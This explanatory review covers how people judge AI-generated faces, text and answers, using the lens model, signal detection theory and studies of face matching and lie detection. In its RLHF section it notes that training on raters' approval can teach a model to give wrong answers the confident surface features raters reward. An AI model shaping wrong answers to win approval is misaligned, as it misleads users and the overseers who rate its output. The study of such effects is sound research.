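# How people rely on surface cues when they judge AI-generated content and AI answers

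## Cues, judges and how accuracy is measured

People make two different judgements about AI output. An authenticity judgement is a decision about whether content comes from a person or a camera, or from an AI, as when someone on a dating app decides whether a profile photograph shows a real person. A correctness judgement is a decision about whether an answer, argument or program is right, as when someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together and decides whether to believe the reply. Knowing where content came from doesn't establish whether it is correct, or the reverse, because people often write nonsense and a language model (a program that generates text) can name the right dose.

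The tasks also differ in how a judgment can be checked. A reader can redo the arithmetic in an answer or run the program, but a photograph or a paragraph seldom allows that kind of test, so the judge has to go by how it looks or reads. A reader who skips the check on an answer, or lacks the knowledge to make it, is in much the same position and has to infer what they can't observe from outward features. Psychologists' standard description of this situation is the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century.

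### The lens model

*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates the model with a tourist in Manhattan who has to guess the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist cannot measure a tower, but can count its floors, compare it with its neighbours, or recall the height of a building back home. Each of these provides a cue, a feature that a judge can perceive and use as evidence. Together, the cues form the "lens" through which the tourist judges the height.

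Each cue in the model has two properties. Cue validity is how strongly the cue is actually related to what a person is judging. Cue utilisation is how strongly, and in which direction, the cue affects the person's judgement. A cue can have either without the other. For example, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites earlier research in which readers took first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author, although these cues were not valid.

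The tourist in the example has a guide who reveals the true height after every guess. With enough feedback, utilisation moves towards validity. Before that, Scholten and colleagues note from several experiments, people tend to rely on the cues that stand out most rather than the most useful ones. Judges of AI content mostly don't get this feedback, because they are rarely told afterwards whether a photograph, for example, was synthetic.

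The cues that stand out are often surface cues, which are easy to notice and can be present whether or not the content is authentic or correct. Examples include smooth skin, the length of an answer and a confident tone. Surface cues can still have some validity, as length does if careful writers tend to write longer answers, although anyone can write a long answer without taking care.

There is good evidence that such features affect people's ratings of AI answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Before rating anything, participants stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and fluency. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and the language of refusal were at least as strongly associated with ratings as textual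 measures of the qualities in the survey. Those textual measures are rough, because qualities like factuality are hard to compute from the words of a reply, and this probably makes length look more important by comparison. The analysis also covers only utilisation. It can't measure the validity of length as a sign of a correct answer, because ratings of how much people liked an answer can't be checked against a true value.

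### Splitting accuracy into three parts

To measure both sides of the lens, a researcher lists some cues, records their values for a set of items, and fits two linear regressions. One predicts the truth from the cues. The other predicts the judge's verdicts from the same cues. The judge's accuracy, here the correlation between verdicts and truth, then breaks down into a product:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs

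G measures how closely the judge's weights on the cues match the weights that best predict the truth. It is calculated as the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. Re measures how well the best weighting of the cues predicts the truth. Rs measures the judge's consistency, meaning how closely a fixed weighting of the cues can reproduce the verdicts.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain the terms with a study of pathologists who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe it was. Re is how well the features of a slide predict how many months the patient lived, and Rs is how consistently a pathologist judges similar slides. G is high if the features that influence the pathologist are the ones associated with survival. The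 correlation between judgement and survival was −.001, which shows that the pathologists failed to predict survival but not which factor was responsible.

The short form leaves out a term for unmodelled knowledge. The full equation adds C × √[(1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²)], where C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained in the truth and in the verdicts. C is positive when the judge picks up something useful that the researcher did not list, or combines cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot capture. Kaufmann and colleagues drop the term because earlier research found an average C of only .08.

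Dropping the C term is a little less safe for the judgements at issue here. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 task environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements, and found an average C of .05. The average was .03 in tasks where the experimenter gave judges the cue values, and .13 where judges had to find the cues themselves, as anyone looking at a face or an essay must. Estimates of G and Re therefore cover only the cues that researchers measured.

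People in these studies did rather well on average. Karelaia and Hogarth report a mean accuracy of .55, with G at .81, Re at .79 and Rs at .80. G was lower in tasks with more than three cues (.71, against .88 with fewer). This matters for faces and essays, which have dozens of possible cues.

Suppose Anna judges profile photographs with a G of 0.9, an Re of 0.3 and an Rs of 0.8, and Ben judges another set with a G of 0.3, an Re of 0.9 and an Rs of 0.8. Both have an accuracy of 0.216, so the breakdown shows a difference between them that their accuracy scores alone would not.

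| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy now | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| With perfect weights (G = 1) | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| With perfectly informative cues (Re = 1) | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| With perfect consistency (Rs = 1) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A course on which features to look for would greatly improve Ben's results but barely help Anna, who already weights the cues nearly as well as anyone could. She needs better evidence, such as a sharper image, a record of where the photograph came from, or a second source. Such evidence would not help Ben unless he also learned to read it. Including the omitted term, with C at .13, would add only about 0.07 to Anna's accuracy and 0.03 to Ben's.

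### Sensitivity and response bias

Many experiments on AI content ask people to judge each item "real" or "fake", and researchers usually analyze these verdicts with signal detection theory. As Wixted (2026) describes it in *Signal Detection Theory*, each item gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of realness. Real items give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary and the two ranges overlap. The judge sets a threshold and answers "real" when an impression exceeds it. The overlap causes errors, and the position of the threshold determines which kind of error is more common.

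Two measures separate these influences. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from real items and the average impression from fakes, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, in which H is the share of real items that the judge calls "real", F is the share of fakes that the judge calls "real", and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve:

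d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A judge who calls 80% of real items and 50% of fakes "real" has a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.42, because the z of 0.80 is 0.84 and the z of 0.50 is 0. Half of the fakes fall above the judge's threshold, so the threshold sits at the average fake. The average real item lies 0.84 higher. A neutral judge's threshold would be midway between the two, so this one is 0.42 too low. A negative c therefore means a leaning towards "real". Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, scored by the same convention, reached an average d′ of 1.30 when telling human voices from generic AI-generated ones.

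The percentage of correct answers mixes the two measures. On a test with equal numbers of real items and fakes, the judge in the example scores 65%. The same judge scores 77% on a test with 90 real items and 10 fakes, and 53% on a test with 10 real items and 90 fakes. Someone who cannot tell the difference and answers "real" every time would score 90% on the test with 90 real items. *Deceptively simple* raises this problem for research on lie detection, where people tend to believe what they hear, so a test with more truths than lies makes them look perceptive.

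Even when a test has equal numbers of each kind of item, a person's readiness to give one answer can still affect the percentage they get correct. Wixted compares two hypothetical people who are shown faces, half old and half new, and asked which they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly calls 50% of the new ones old. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet they are equally good at telling old faces from new (both have a d′ of 2.0), and the second person is just readier to say "old".

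Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread, and that researchers cannot test this with yes-or-no answers. Small differences in d′ between groups with very different biases are therefore somewhat suspect.

A d′ of zero means performance at chance. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to people mixing up the response buttons, but in research on AI content they can also reflect how real the items look to people. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, one group of ordinary viewers averaged −0.49, so the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the real ones. A general tendency to answer "real" could not produce this result. Laubrock argues that such a bias shifts the threshold for all items alike, while below-chance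 sensitivity means that the judge perceives the evidence in the wrong order.

In the lens model, Re and Rs cannot fall below zero, so if C is negligible, accuracy can be negative only when G is negative, which means the judge is treating signs of the fake as signs of the real. Weak cues alone would leave people guessing, with accuracy at about zero.

The measures d′ and c also apply to judgements of correctness. H is then the share of right answers that a judge accepts, and F, the false approval rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. A reviewer who accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has the same d′ and c as in the worked case. The false approval rate can rise because the reviewer has become worse at telling right from wrong or has become more lenient, and both measures are needed to distinguish these causes.

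### How ratings become training

Developers use human judgements to train models as well as to test them, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the classic method, which they used at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then compared different outputs for the same prompt and indicated which they preferred. From comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how people would rate an answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers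 more likely. The reward model's scores replaced human labels in this stage.

Judges' errors enter the training process through their comparisons and can carry over into the language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want. If contractors give a confident tone too much weight, the reward model learns that weight, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Judgement researchers have long known a milder version of this problem, which arises when a linear model of a judge replaces the judge. The model removes the judge's inconsistency, so that Rs becomes 1, but keeps the judge's weights, mistaken or not. In the studies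 that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, these models were more accurate on average than the judges they copied (.64 against .55), but the items being judged were not optimised to score well. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process that includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, which a rater's preference for confidence does not directly affect.

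### Four views of why judges err

Researchers who agree that people misjudge AI output can still disagree about which term of the equation explains the errors. One view is that G is low because people rely on other cues even though informative ones are available. A second is that Re is low, so even a judge who weighted the cues ideally would have too little to go on. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reached this conclusion about lie detection. A third is that G and Re are both adequate until the cues become contaminated, as when a polished style that used to take knowledge and effort starts to appear in good and bad work alike. A fourth is that training a model on a judge's approval itself lowers Re, because the model learns to give its wrong answers the features that the judge rewards in right ones.

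## The view that judges rely on the wrong cues

According to the first of these views, the weak point is G, because people neglect good cues or even take them as signs of the opposite. Poor accuracy alone cannot establish this, since all four views predict it. There must also be evidence that the neglected cues were good.

Much of the relevant evidence comes from face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, or whether a photograph shows the person in front of them. The photographs are all real, but a viewer who doesn't know the person has to go by how the pictures look, as does someone judging whether a face is synthetic.

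### Matching unfamiliar faces

To measure this skill in *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*, Burton, White and McNeill (2010) photographed 304 volunteers with a still camera and a video camera about 15 minutes apart. They made 168 pairs from these pictures, all in the same full-face pose with a neutral expression, and removed the background and clothing. Half of the pairs show the same person twice, and the rest show two people whose faces viewers in a pilot study had found especially alike. Test-takers see both pictures side by side and have unlimited time.

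On this test, 300 people aged 18 to 80 averaged 89.9% correct, even though the task sounds easy. Half of them made at least 13 mistakes, and the least accurate quarter made at least 24. Their d′ (sensitivity) was 2.91, and they were very slightly biased towards answering "same". On a short version with the 40 hardest pairs, 194 new volunteers averaged 81.3%. *Face matching and metacognition* cites an average of 74.5% on a newer version, which varies expression, head angle and distance from the camera.

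Burton and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people almost never made such mistakes with faces they knew. But people can draw on years of memories when they look at a friend's picture, so this doesn't prove that the pictures alone contain enough information for a stranger. The range of scores is better evidence. Scores ran from 62% to 100%, so at least one person got every pair right using the same photographs as everyone else.

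Doing the task for a living doesn't seem to help much. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office, who had worked there for an average of eight and a half years. All but three had taken a short course in comparing faces. In the first test, 34 students went from desk to desk with numbered cards. At each desk, the officer typed in the card's number, saw a photograph on a laptop for ten seconds, and decided whether it showed the student standing there. The students did not know which cards were fraudulent, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer.

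The 30 officers who took this test wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The test was easier than the job at a real counter because the photographs were only a few days old. The researchers also had to choose each impostor's picture from a varied group of 17 people of the same sex, whereas a real fraudster can look for a close lookalike.

Two years later the researchers tested 27 officers and 38 students on 84 pairs of photographs each. Each pair put a new picture next to one that was two years old or came from a current identity document. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, at 70.9% on pairs that showed the same person and 89.4% on pairs that did not. The officers took much longer to decide and did slightly better in only one of four conditions. On the short Glasgow test, 30 officers averaged 79.2%, about the same as the general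 public. Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* likewise found no advantage for passport officers who choose among a program's suggested matches. White and colleagues suspect that officers don't improve because they rarely find out when they were wrong.

The kind of mistake changed between the two main tests. A judge with the officers' error rates at the desk would have a response bias (c) of about −0.24, a leaning towards "same", while one with the error rates from the photographs would have a c of about +0.35, towards "different". White and colleagues' explanation is that an old photograph gradually becomes less like its owner without becoming more like anyone else. If so, people were responding to how alike the pictures looked.

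Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, tested this link by asking 51 people to match the 40 pairs from the short Glasgow test and to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked. The more alike two pictures of one person looked, the more often viewers got the pair right (a correlation of .81 across pairs). For pictures of two people the correlation was −.72, so viewers often mistook strangers who resembled each other for one person. Overall likeness is therefore a cue with very high utilisation. It also has some validity, since accuracy would otherwise be at chance. But two photographs of one person can look different and two strangers can look alike, so to do better, a viewer has to know which similarities indicate identity.

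### Hair, ears and facial marks

Psychologists divide the face into internal features, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and external ones, mainly the hair and the outline of the head. *The Significance of Hair for Face Recognition* (Toseeb, Keeble and Bryant, 2012) reviews the evidence that external features matter more for recognizing unfamiliar faces than familiar ones. In a well-known demonstration, Sinha and Poggio put the eyes, nose and mouth of Bill Clinton, then US president, inside the hair and head of his vice-president, Al Gore. At a casual glance, the result looks like Gore. In several experiments, viewers matched strangers' faces better from the external features alone than from the internal ones alone. In one of these experiments, viewers did equally well with either set alone after three days of getting to know the faces.

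The habit may depend on experience. In another experiment, Egyptian viewers did better with internal features, perhaps because they often see women in headscarves, which cover the hair.

These results may overstate how useful hair is as a cue. In some of the best-known matching experiments the photographs came from the same day, which, as Burton and colleagues point out, removes differences in hairstyle. Hair can be quite informative under those conditions but nearly useless on an eight-year-old passport, because people can change their hair in an afternoon and many strangers have the same haircut.

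Toseeb and colleagues tested how hair affects face recognition. Their 112 participants studied photographs of 12 South Asian women for six seconds each, some with hair visible and some cropped to the inner face. After a two-minute word search, they tried to pick out the 12 from a set of 24. Participants who saw each face again in its original form recognised the cropped faces as well as the ones with hair. Adding or removing the hair between the two stages made recognition much worse. The result applies only indirectly to passport checks, because the study tested memory and hair was added or removed rather than restyled.

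There is also some evidence that hair and outline are not the main source of error. In the mismatched Glasgow pairs, viewers rated the similarity of the two heads' outlines at an average of 4.64 on a seven-point scale, against 3.63 for the eyes and 3.61 for the nose. Anyone who went by the outline would have accepted many pairs of strangers as the same person. But Fysh and Bindemann found that accuracy on these pairs was more closely related to how similar the eyes, nose and mouth looked (correlations of −.54 to −.62) than to how similar the outline looked (−.37, not statistically significant). With only 20 pairs, the difference between those correlations could be due to chance, but the result suggests that people also go wrong when they look at the middle of the face.

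Studying people who do the task well is a better way to find out where others should look. Forensic facial examiners compare faces for police and courts, slowly and feature by feature. *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which examiners and novices rated the similarity of 11 features in each pair of faces before deciding whether the pair showed the same person. The researchers then calculated how well each feature's ratings predicted the right answer, which is a measure of cue validity.

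For examiners, the best predictors were the ears and facial marks such as scars, moles and freckles, which they also said were the most useful. Novices considered these only moderately useful and favoured the eyes and face shape, although face shape was one of the two weakest predictors in the examiners' ratings. Examiners averaged 89% correct and novices 78%. Other professionals have preferences similar to the examiners'. In *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children*, 52.5% of practitioners mentioned ears when they described their strategies, and only 5% mentioned hair.

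Examiners apparently also judge each feature more accurately, so only part of their advantage comes from which features they prefer. Their similarity ratings were much more closely related to the truth than the novices' ratings. A novice may look at a useful feature, such as the ear, and still misjudge whether it matches.

In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) showed 27 specialists from US federal agencies two faces and a third, completely covered face that belonged to one of the two people. The specialists uncovered the third face one feature at a time and lost points for every feature after the first. When they could choose the feature, they decided after seeing only one in 76% of trials, and it was usually the ears. Across the experiment, specialists who saw only the ears were right 93% of the time, compared with the 50% expected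 from guessing. Facial marks were not among the options, because many faces have none.

Even these specialists did not weight the features ideally. They seldom chose the forehead, although it led to the right answer in 94% of the trials where it was the only feature they saw. Because there were few such trials, the true figure could be as low as 71%. Across the nine features, the correlation between how often specialists chose a feature and how often it led them to the right answer was only .24 and not statistically significant. Hahn and colleagues also stress that a feature's usefulness varies a lot from face to face, so no single feature is best for every face.

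While preparing the experiment, they asked 34 non-specialists to rate how similar different people's features looked. These raters, too, found that ears varied most from person to person. This supports the wrong-cues view, because it suggests that ordinary viewers can see the variation in ears but don't think to use it. Less is known about how stable ears and other features are over the years. *Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults*, a guide from the US forensic standards body OSAC, bases its ratings mainly on practitioners' consensus and has since been replaced by a newer standard.

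### AI faces that look more human than people

People use valid cues too little in face matching, and with AI-generated faces some people use them the wrong way round, taking signs that a face is AI-generated as signs that it is human. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported that people could not tell real faces from ones made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. Miller, Steward and colleagues reanalysed the data from 315 participants in *AI Hyperrealism* (2023) and found that the results differed between White faces and other faces. For faces that were not White, people called 50.5% of the AI faces and 51.3% of the real ones human, so they were guessing. For White faces, they called 69.5% of the AI faces human, against 52.2% of the real ones, and d′ was −0.59. Miller and colleagues called this reversal AI hyperrealism.

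They had predicted something like it from face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. The theory treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, with the average face at the centre and less typical faces further out. Most human faces cluster near the centre. These faces are easy to confuse and hard to remember, but they also look familiar and attractive. Faces further out have fewer neighbours and stand out more.

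An image generator learns the most common patterns in its training photographs, so its faces should be closer to the average than real faces are. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, which might explain why the reversal appeared only for White faces. Miller and colleagues did not test that explanation, which would require comparing generators with different training sets.

Their first experiment used Nightingale and Farid's 100 White AI faces and 100 photographs of real White people. Nightingale and Farid had matched each photograph to an AI face on traits such as sex, posture and expression, and had removed AI images with visible faults. The judges were 124 White adults living in the United States. Each judge saw 100 faces, half of them AI-generated, decided whether each face was human or AI, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

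The judges called 65.9% of the AI faces human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones, and their average d′ was −0.49. The three faces they most often called human were all AI-generated, and 93% of those who saw the first of them called it human. About 90% said that one real man's face was AI-generated. The best judge scored 80%.

The judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On real faces, people who made fewer errors were more confident. The reverse was true on AI faces, where confidence rose with the number of errors (a correlation of .39). Miller and colleagues also calculated whether each judge was more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, after adjusting for differences in people's overall confidence. For 59% of judges, confidence was no higher for right answers and, if anything, was higher for wrong ones. Following a misleading cue could produce this pattern, because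 people can be most confident when the cue is most pronounced, whereas guessing would not.

To find the misleading cues, Miller and colleagues ran a second experiment with 610 new participants, who did not know that any of the faces were artificial. Each participant rated faces on one of 14 attributes, such as how memorable the face was or how smooth the skin looked. Four attributes came from face-space theory, nine came from what judges in the first experiment said they had looked at, and the last was age. About 20 people rated each face on each attribute, and the researchers averaged their ratings to give every face 14 scores.

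The researchers then fitted a lens model, using the share of judges in the first experiment who had called a face human as the verdict on that face. An attribute's contribution to accuracy is its validity multiplied by its utilisation. This is positive if judges interpret the cue correctly and negative if they take it as a sign of the opposite.

Three attributes had reliably negative contributions, and proportion had by far the largest (−.47). AI faces looked better proportioned than real ones, and judges took good proportions as a sign of a real person. AI faces also looked more familiar, and judges took familiarity as a sign of a real person too (−.11). Real faces were more memorable, but judges tended to call memorable faces AI (−.10).

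Judges read some other cues correctly. AI faces were more attractive and more symmetrical, and judges were suspicious of both (.15 each). Consistent lighting also helped a little (.07). But the misread cues outweighed these, with a combined effect of −.67, against .37 for the cues judges read correctly.

Judges relied on smooth skin more than on almost any other cue, and the smoother the skin, the less often they called a face human. But smoothness made only a small contribution to accuracy, which was not statistically significant, so the AI faces cannot have been much smoother than the real ones. The AI faces were more average than the real ones, as face-space theory predicts, but judges did not use averageness as a cue.

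The attributes contained a lot of information about whether a face was AI-generated or real. Miller and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, to tell the two apart using only ordinary people's average ratings of each face on the 14 attributes. It was right 94% of the time on faces it had not trained on, while people who were asked to judge whether faces were AI or real did worse than chance.

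These results allow a rough estimate of G. Across faces, the correlation between being real and the share of judges who said "human" was −.41. The 14 ratings explained 62% of the variation in those shares, which makes Rs about .79. The classifier's verdicts correlated about .88 with the truth, which can stand in for Re. If unmodelled knowledge played no part, G was about −0.6. With perfect weights, the same evidence and consistency would have produced a correlation of about .70. The estimate treats the whole group as one judge, and a random forest can find patterns that a linear regression can't, so the exact value means little, but G is very likely negative.

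Still, the 94% overstates what one person could have achieved. The classifier was trained on labelled examples and used ratings averaged across some 20 people for each attribute, which smooths out individual error. A judge in the first experiment had only their own impressions and no correct answers to learn from. The study is also correlational. Nobody altered the proportions of a face to see whether verdicts changed, and proportion may stand for something else that the 14 ratings missed. The AI-generated faces all came from a single generator, and newer generators may not leave the same traces.

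### AI-written self-descriptions

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found that people also rely on the wrong cues when they judge text. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions for online profiles. Some came from real Airbnb hosts, freelancers or users of the dating site OkCupid. The others came from GPT-2 or GPT-3, early OpenAI language models that the researchers had trained further on thousands of real profiles. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified the source 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bonus for accuracy made no difference.

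Although accuracy was close to chance, readers agreed about the same text slightly more often than they would have by guessing, so they must have shared some ideas about how an AI writes. When the researchers asked for reasons, people often said that family stories, life experience, first-person writing and a warm tone suggested a human author.

People don't always know why they made a decision, so Jakesch and colleagues also measured features of the texts. They counted some by computer and hired a further 1,300 people to mark passages that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then fitted two regressions, one to predict whether readers suspected AI and one to predict whether AI had written the text. The odds ratios below are for selected features. A value above 1 means that the feature was associated with higher odds of that outcome.

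| Feature | Reader suspects AI | AI is the author |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (not significant) |

Readers were right to treat nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing, but they gave repetition far too little weight. They mistook four other features for signs of the wrong kind of author. For example, contractions such as "I'm" made a text seem human but were more common in the AI's writing, and unusual word pairs made a text seem AI-generated but were more common in people's writing. Family words had one of the strongest effects on readers' judgments, but neither they nor first-person pronouns detectably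 indicated whether a person or the AI had written the text.

The researchers then tested whether someone could exploit these habits. They had the language models write many new self-descriptions and used models of readers' past verdicts to pick the fifth that readers were most likely to think human. In three further experiments with 200 participants each, readers judged 65.7% of a sample of these texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of human-written texts and 51.6% of ordinary AI texts. For freelancers' profiles, they judged 71% of the selected texts to be human.

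The researchers achieved this by choosing among the language models' outputs, without improving the models. The experiments are also a stronger test than the regressions, because the researchers had to predict how new readers would judge new texts. But only the dating profiles were selected using the listed features alone. The researchers selected the Airbnb profiles with a language model trained to predict readers' verdicts, and the freelancers' profiles with a combination of the two methods. Some of the effect may therefore come from qualities that nobody has named.

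The wrong-cues view explains less for these texts than it does for faces. The regression on the listed features predicted only 57.6% of readers' verdicts, which suggests that much of their judgment was inconsistent or idiosyncratic. The valid cues were also weak. Jakesch and colleagues tested a simple rule that classified a text as AI-generated if at least a third of the people who had marked it found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, well below the 94% that Miller's classifier achieved with faces. Dropping their bad habits would have improved readers' accuracy by only about seven percentage points.

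### Redirecting attention

If people go wrong because they rely on the wrong cues, the remedy is to tell them which ones to use. Towler and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which one minute of instruction about a single anatomical detail raised novices' accuracy at sexing day-old chicks by nearly 40%, to the level of professionals with decades of experience. Their own six-minute course on ears and facial marks improved novices' face matching by only 6%.

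On this view, telling judges to try harder should do little. Effort can make a judge more consistent, which raises Rs, but it doesn't change what the judge looks for. When G is negative, greater consistency makes accuracy worse. The evidence fits this view reasonably well, since the bonus didn't help Jakesch's readers, and the passport officers took much longer than the students for almost no gain.

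General advice to examine details doesn't seem to be enough either. The officers' course had told them to break the face into parts and compare each one. Towler and colleagues report that professional courses of this kind do not improve accuracy, possibly because they don't teach which parts matter most. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* describes an experiment in which rating the features one by one helped people recognise two pictures of the same person but didn't help them reject pictures of different people, as they would need to do to catch an impostor.

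Developers could also change the content to suit the judges. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that AI systems could avoid informal speech and other features that people wrongly take as signs of a human writer, or write in a recognisable "AI accent". Readers' existing habits would then lead them to the right answer. This works only if whoever runs the system cooperates, and a fraudster has good reason to refuse.

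Teaching people better cues can help only while those cues stay valid. Miller and colleagues think that training people to use the right attributes might improve their accuracy, but warn that it could also make them overconfident once changes in the technology make those attributes out of date. They think it may be more useful to teach people how realistic AI faces have become, so that people trust their own impressions less.

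## The view that usable cues are too weak or short-lived

Someone who knows every reliable sign of a fake photograph will still do badly if the signs are faint or disappear when a new generator comes out. On the second view, therefore, people judge poorly because the cues have low predictive value (Re), not because people use them badly. The best evidence comes from lie detection, where many researchers had long assumed that people were looking for the wrong signs.

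### Why people miss lies

In a typical lie-detection study, some volunteers lie on camera, others tell the truth, and a second group judges which is which. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no training or equipment. The judges averaged 54% correct, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. A judge with those rates would have a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.20 and a response bias (c) of about −0.18, a slight leaning towards believing people.

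People's beliefs about liars are mostly mistaken, which made the wrong-cues explanation seem obvious. A survey in 58 countries found that the most common belief in 51 of them linked gaze to lying, but looking away is not a valid sign of a lie. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond tested the explanation in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a set of four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies.

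The first measured cue utilisation. Using 153 samples of speakers, Hartwig and Bond correlated how much speakers showed each of 66 cues with how deceptive judges thought the speakers were. Judges were most suspicious of people who seemed incompetent (a correlation of .59), and also distrusted those who seemed ambivalent (.49). Eye contact had a correlation of only −.15, weaker than most, so people who say they watch a liar's eyes apparently rely on other cues.

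The second meta-analysis compared utilisation with validity for the 57 cues that earlier researchers had also tested against actual lying. Utilisation and validity had a correlation of .59, so people generally relied more on the more valid cues. But they relied on cues too heavily. On average, a cue's relation to the verdict had a strength of .25, compared with .09 for its relation to lying. The gap was statistically significant for 22 cues, and judges gave all 22 too much weight. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably took as a sign of honesty when it was a sign of lying, or the reverse.

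Those utilisation and validity figures came from different sets of studies, so the third meta-analysis used 25 samples in which researchers had measured both for the same speakers. The correlation between the two rose to .72, although it ranged from −.68 to .97 in individual samples. Judges were more accurate in samples where utilisation matched validity more closely.

The fourth dealt with several cues at once and filled in the lens model equation. In 59 analyses that predicted lying from two or more cues, Re averaged .36. In 30 that predicted judges' verdicts, Rs averaged .63. Accuracy, as a correlation, was already known to be about .21, which leaves G as the only unknown:

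G = .21 / (.36 × .63) = .93

On these figures, weighting the cues perfectly would raise accuracy only from .21 to .23, while perfectly informative cues would raise it to .59. For comparison, Re averaged about .80 in the judgement tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that lies leave few traces in behaviour.

This is nearly the opposite of what the wrong-cues view predicts, and it would explain why telling people what to look for has done little to improve lie detection. The spread of scores suggests the same thing. A few people got nearly everything right in face matching, but individuals barely differ in lie detection, and professionals who assess credibility do no better than anyone else.

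The figure of .93 is uncertain because none of these studies measured G. Hartwig and Bond inferred it from averages over different sets of studies, assuming that C, the term for unmodelled knowledge, was zero. They note that if C were between .02 and .06, as in other judgement research, G would be between .86 and .73. G could be lower still, because lie-catchers have to find the cues for themselves, and Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of .13 in tasks of that kind. With that value, G would be about .51, and perfect weights alone would raise accuracy to about .32, the same as perfectly informative cues alone. The second and third meta-analyses don't depend on C, so they still support the finding that judges mostly read the cues in the right direction. But it is less clear than the .93 figure suggests how much of the remaining error comes from weak cues.

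### From liars to generated content

There is reason to expect the same problem with AI output. Hartwig and Bond think lies are hard to detect because people get plenty of practice at lying, and because liars and honest speakers both try to seem credible. Developers likewise train image generators to produce pictures that resemble real photographs, and they may remove any visible difference in the next version.

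But part of this result may not apply to photographs. Hartwig and Bond speculate that people's intuitions about lies are fairly good because people discover enough lies in everyday life to learn from them. People get much less feedback of this kind about photographs, so they may weight the already weak cues badly.

Re, which measures how well the available cues can predict whether content is AI-generated, also differs greatly between kinds of content. The faces in Miller and colleagues' experiment contained plenty of usable cues, but the AI-written profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied contained few, so the weak-cues view fits the profiles much better.

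### Near-chance results across media

*As Good as a Coin Toss*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, tested detection under conditions closer to ordinary browsing. In online surveys that imitated a news feed, 1,276 people classified images, audio clips, silent videos and videos with sound as authentic or synthetic. The synthetic items were the kind anyone could make with publicly available tools at the time.

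Participants were right 51.2% of the time. They scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. They correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. These rates give a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about −0.33, so people could hardly tell the difference and leaned towards "real". Those who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those who had never heard much about it scored 51.1%.

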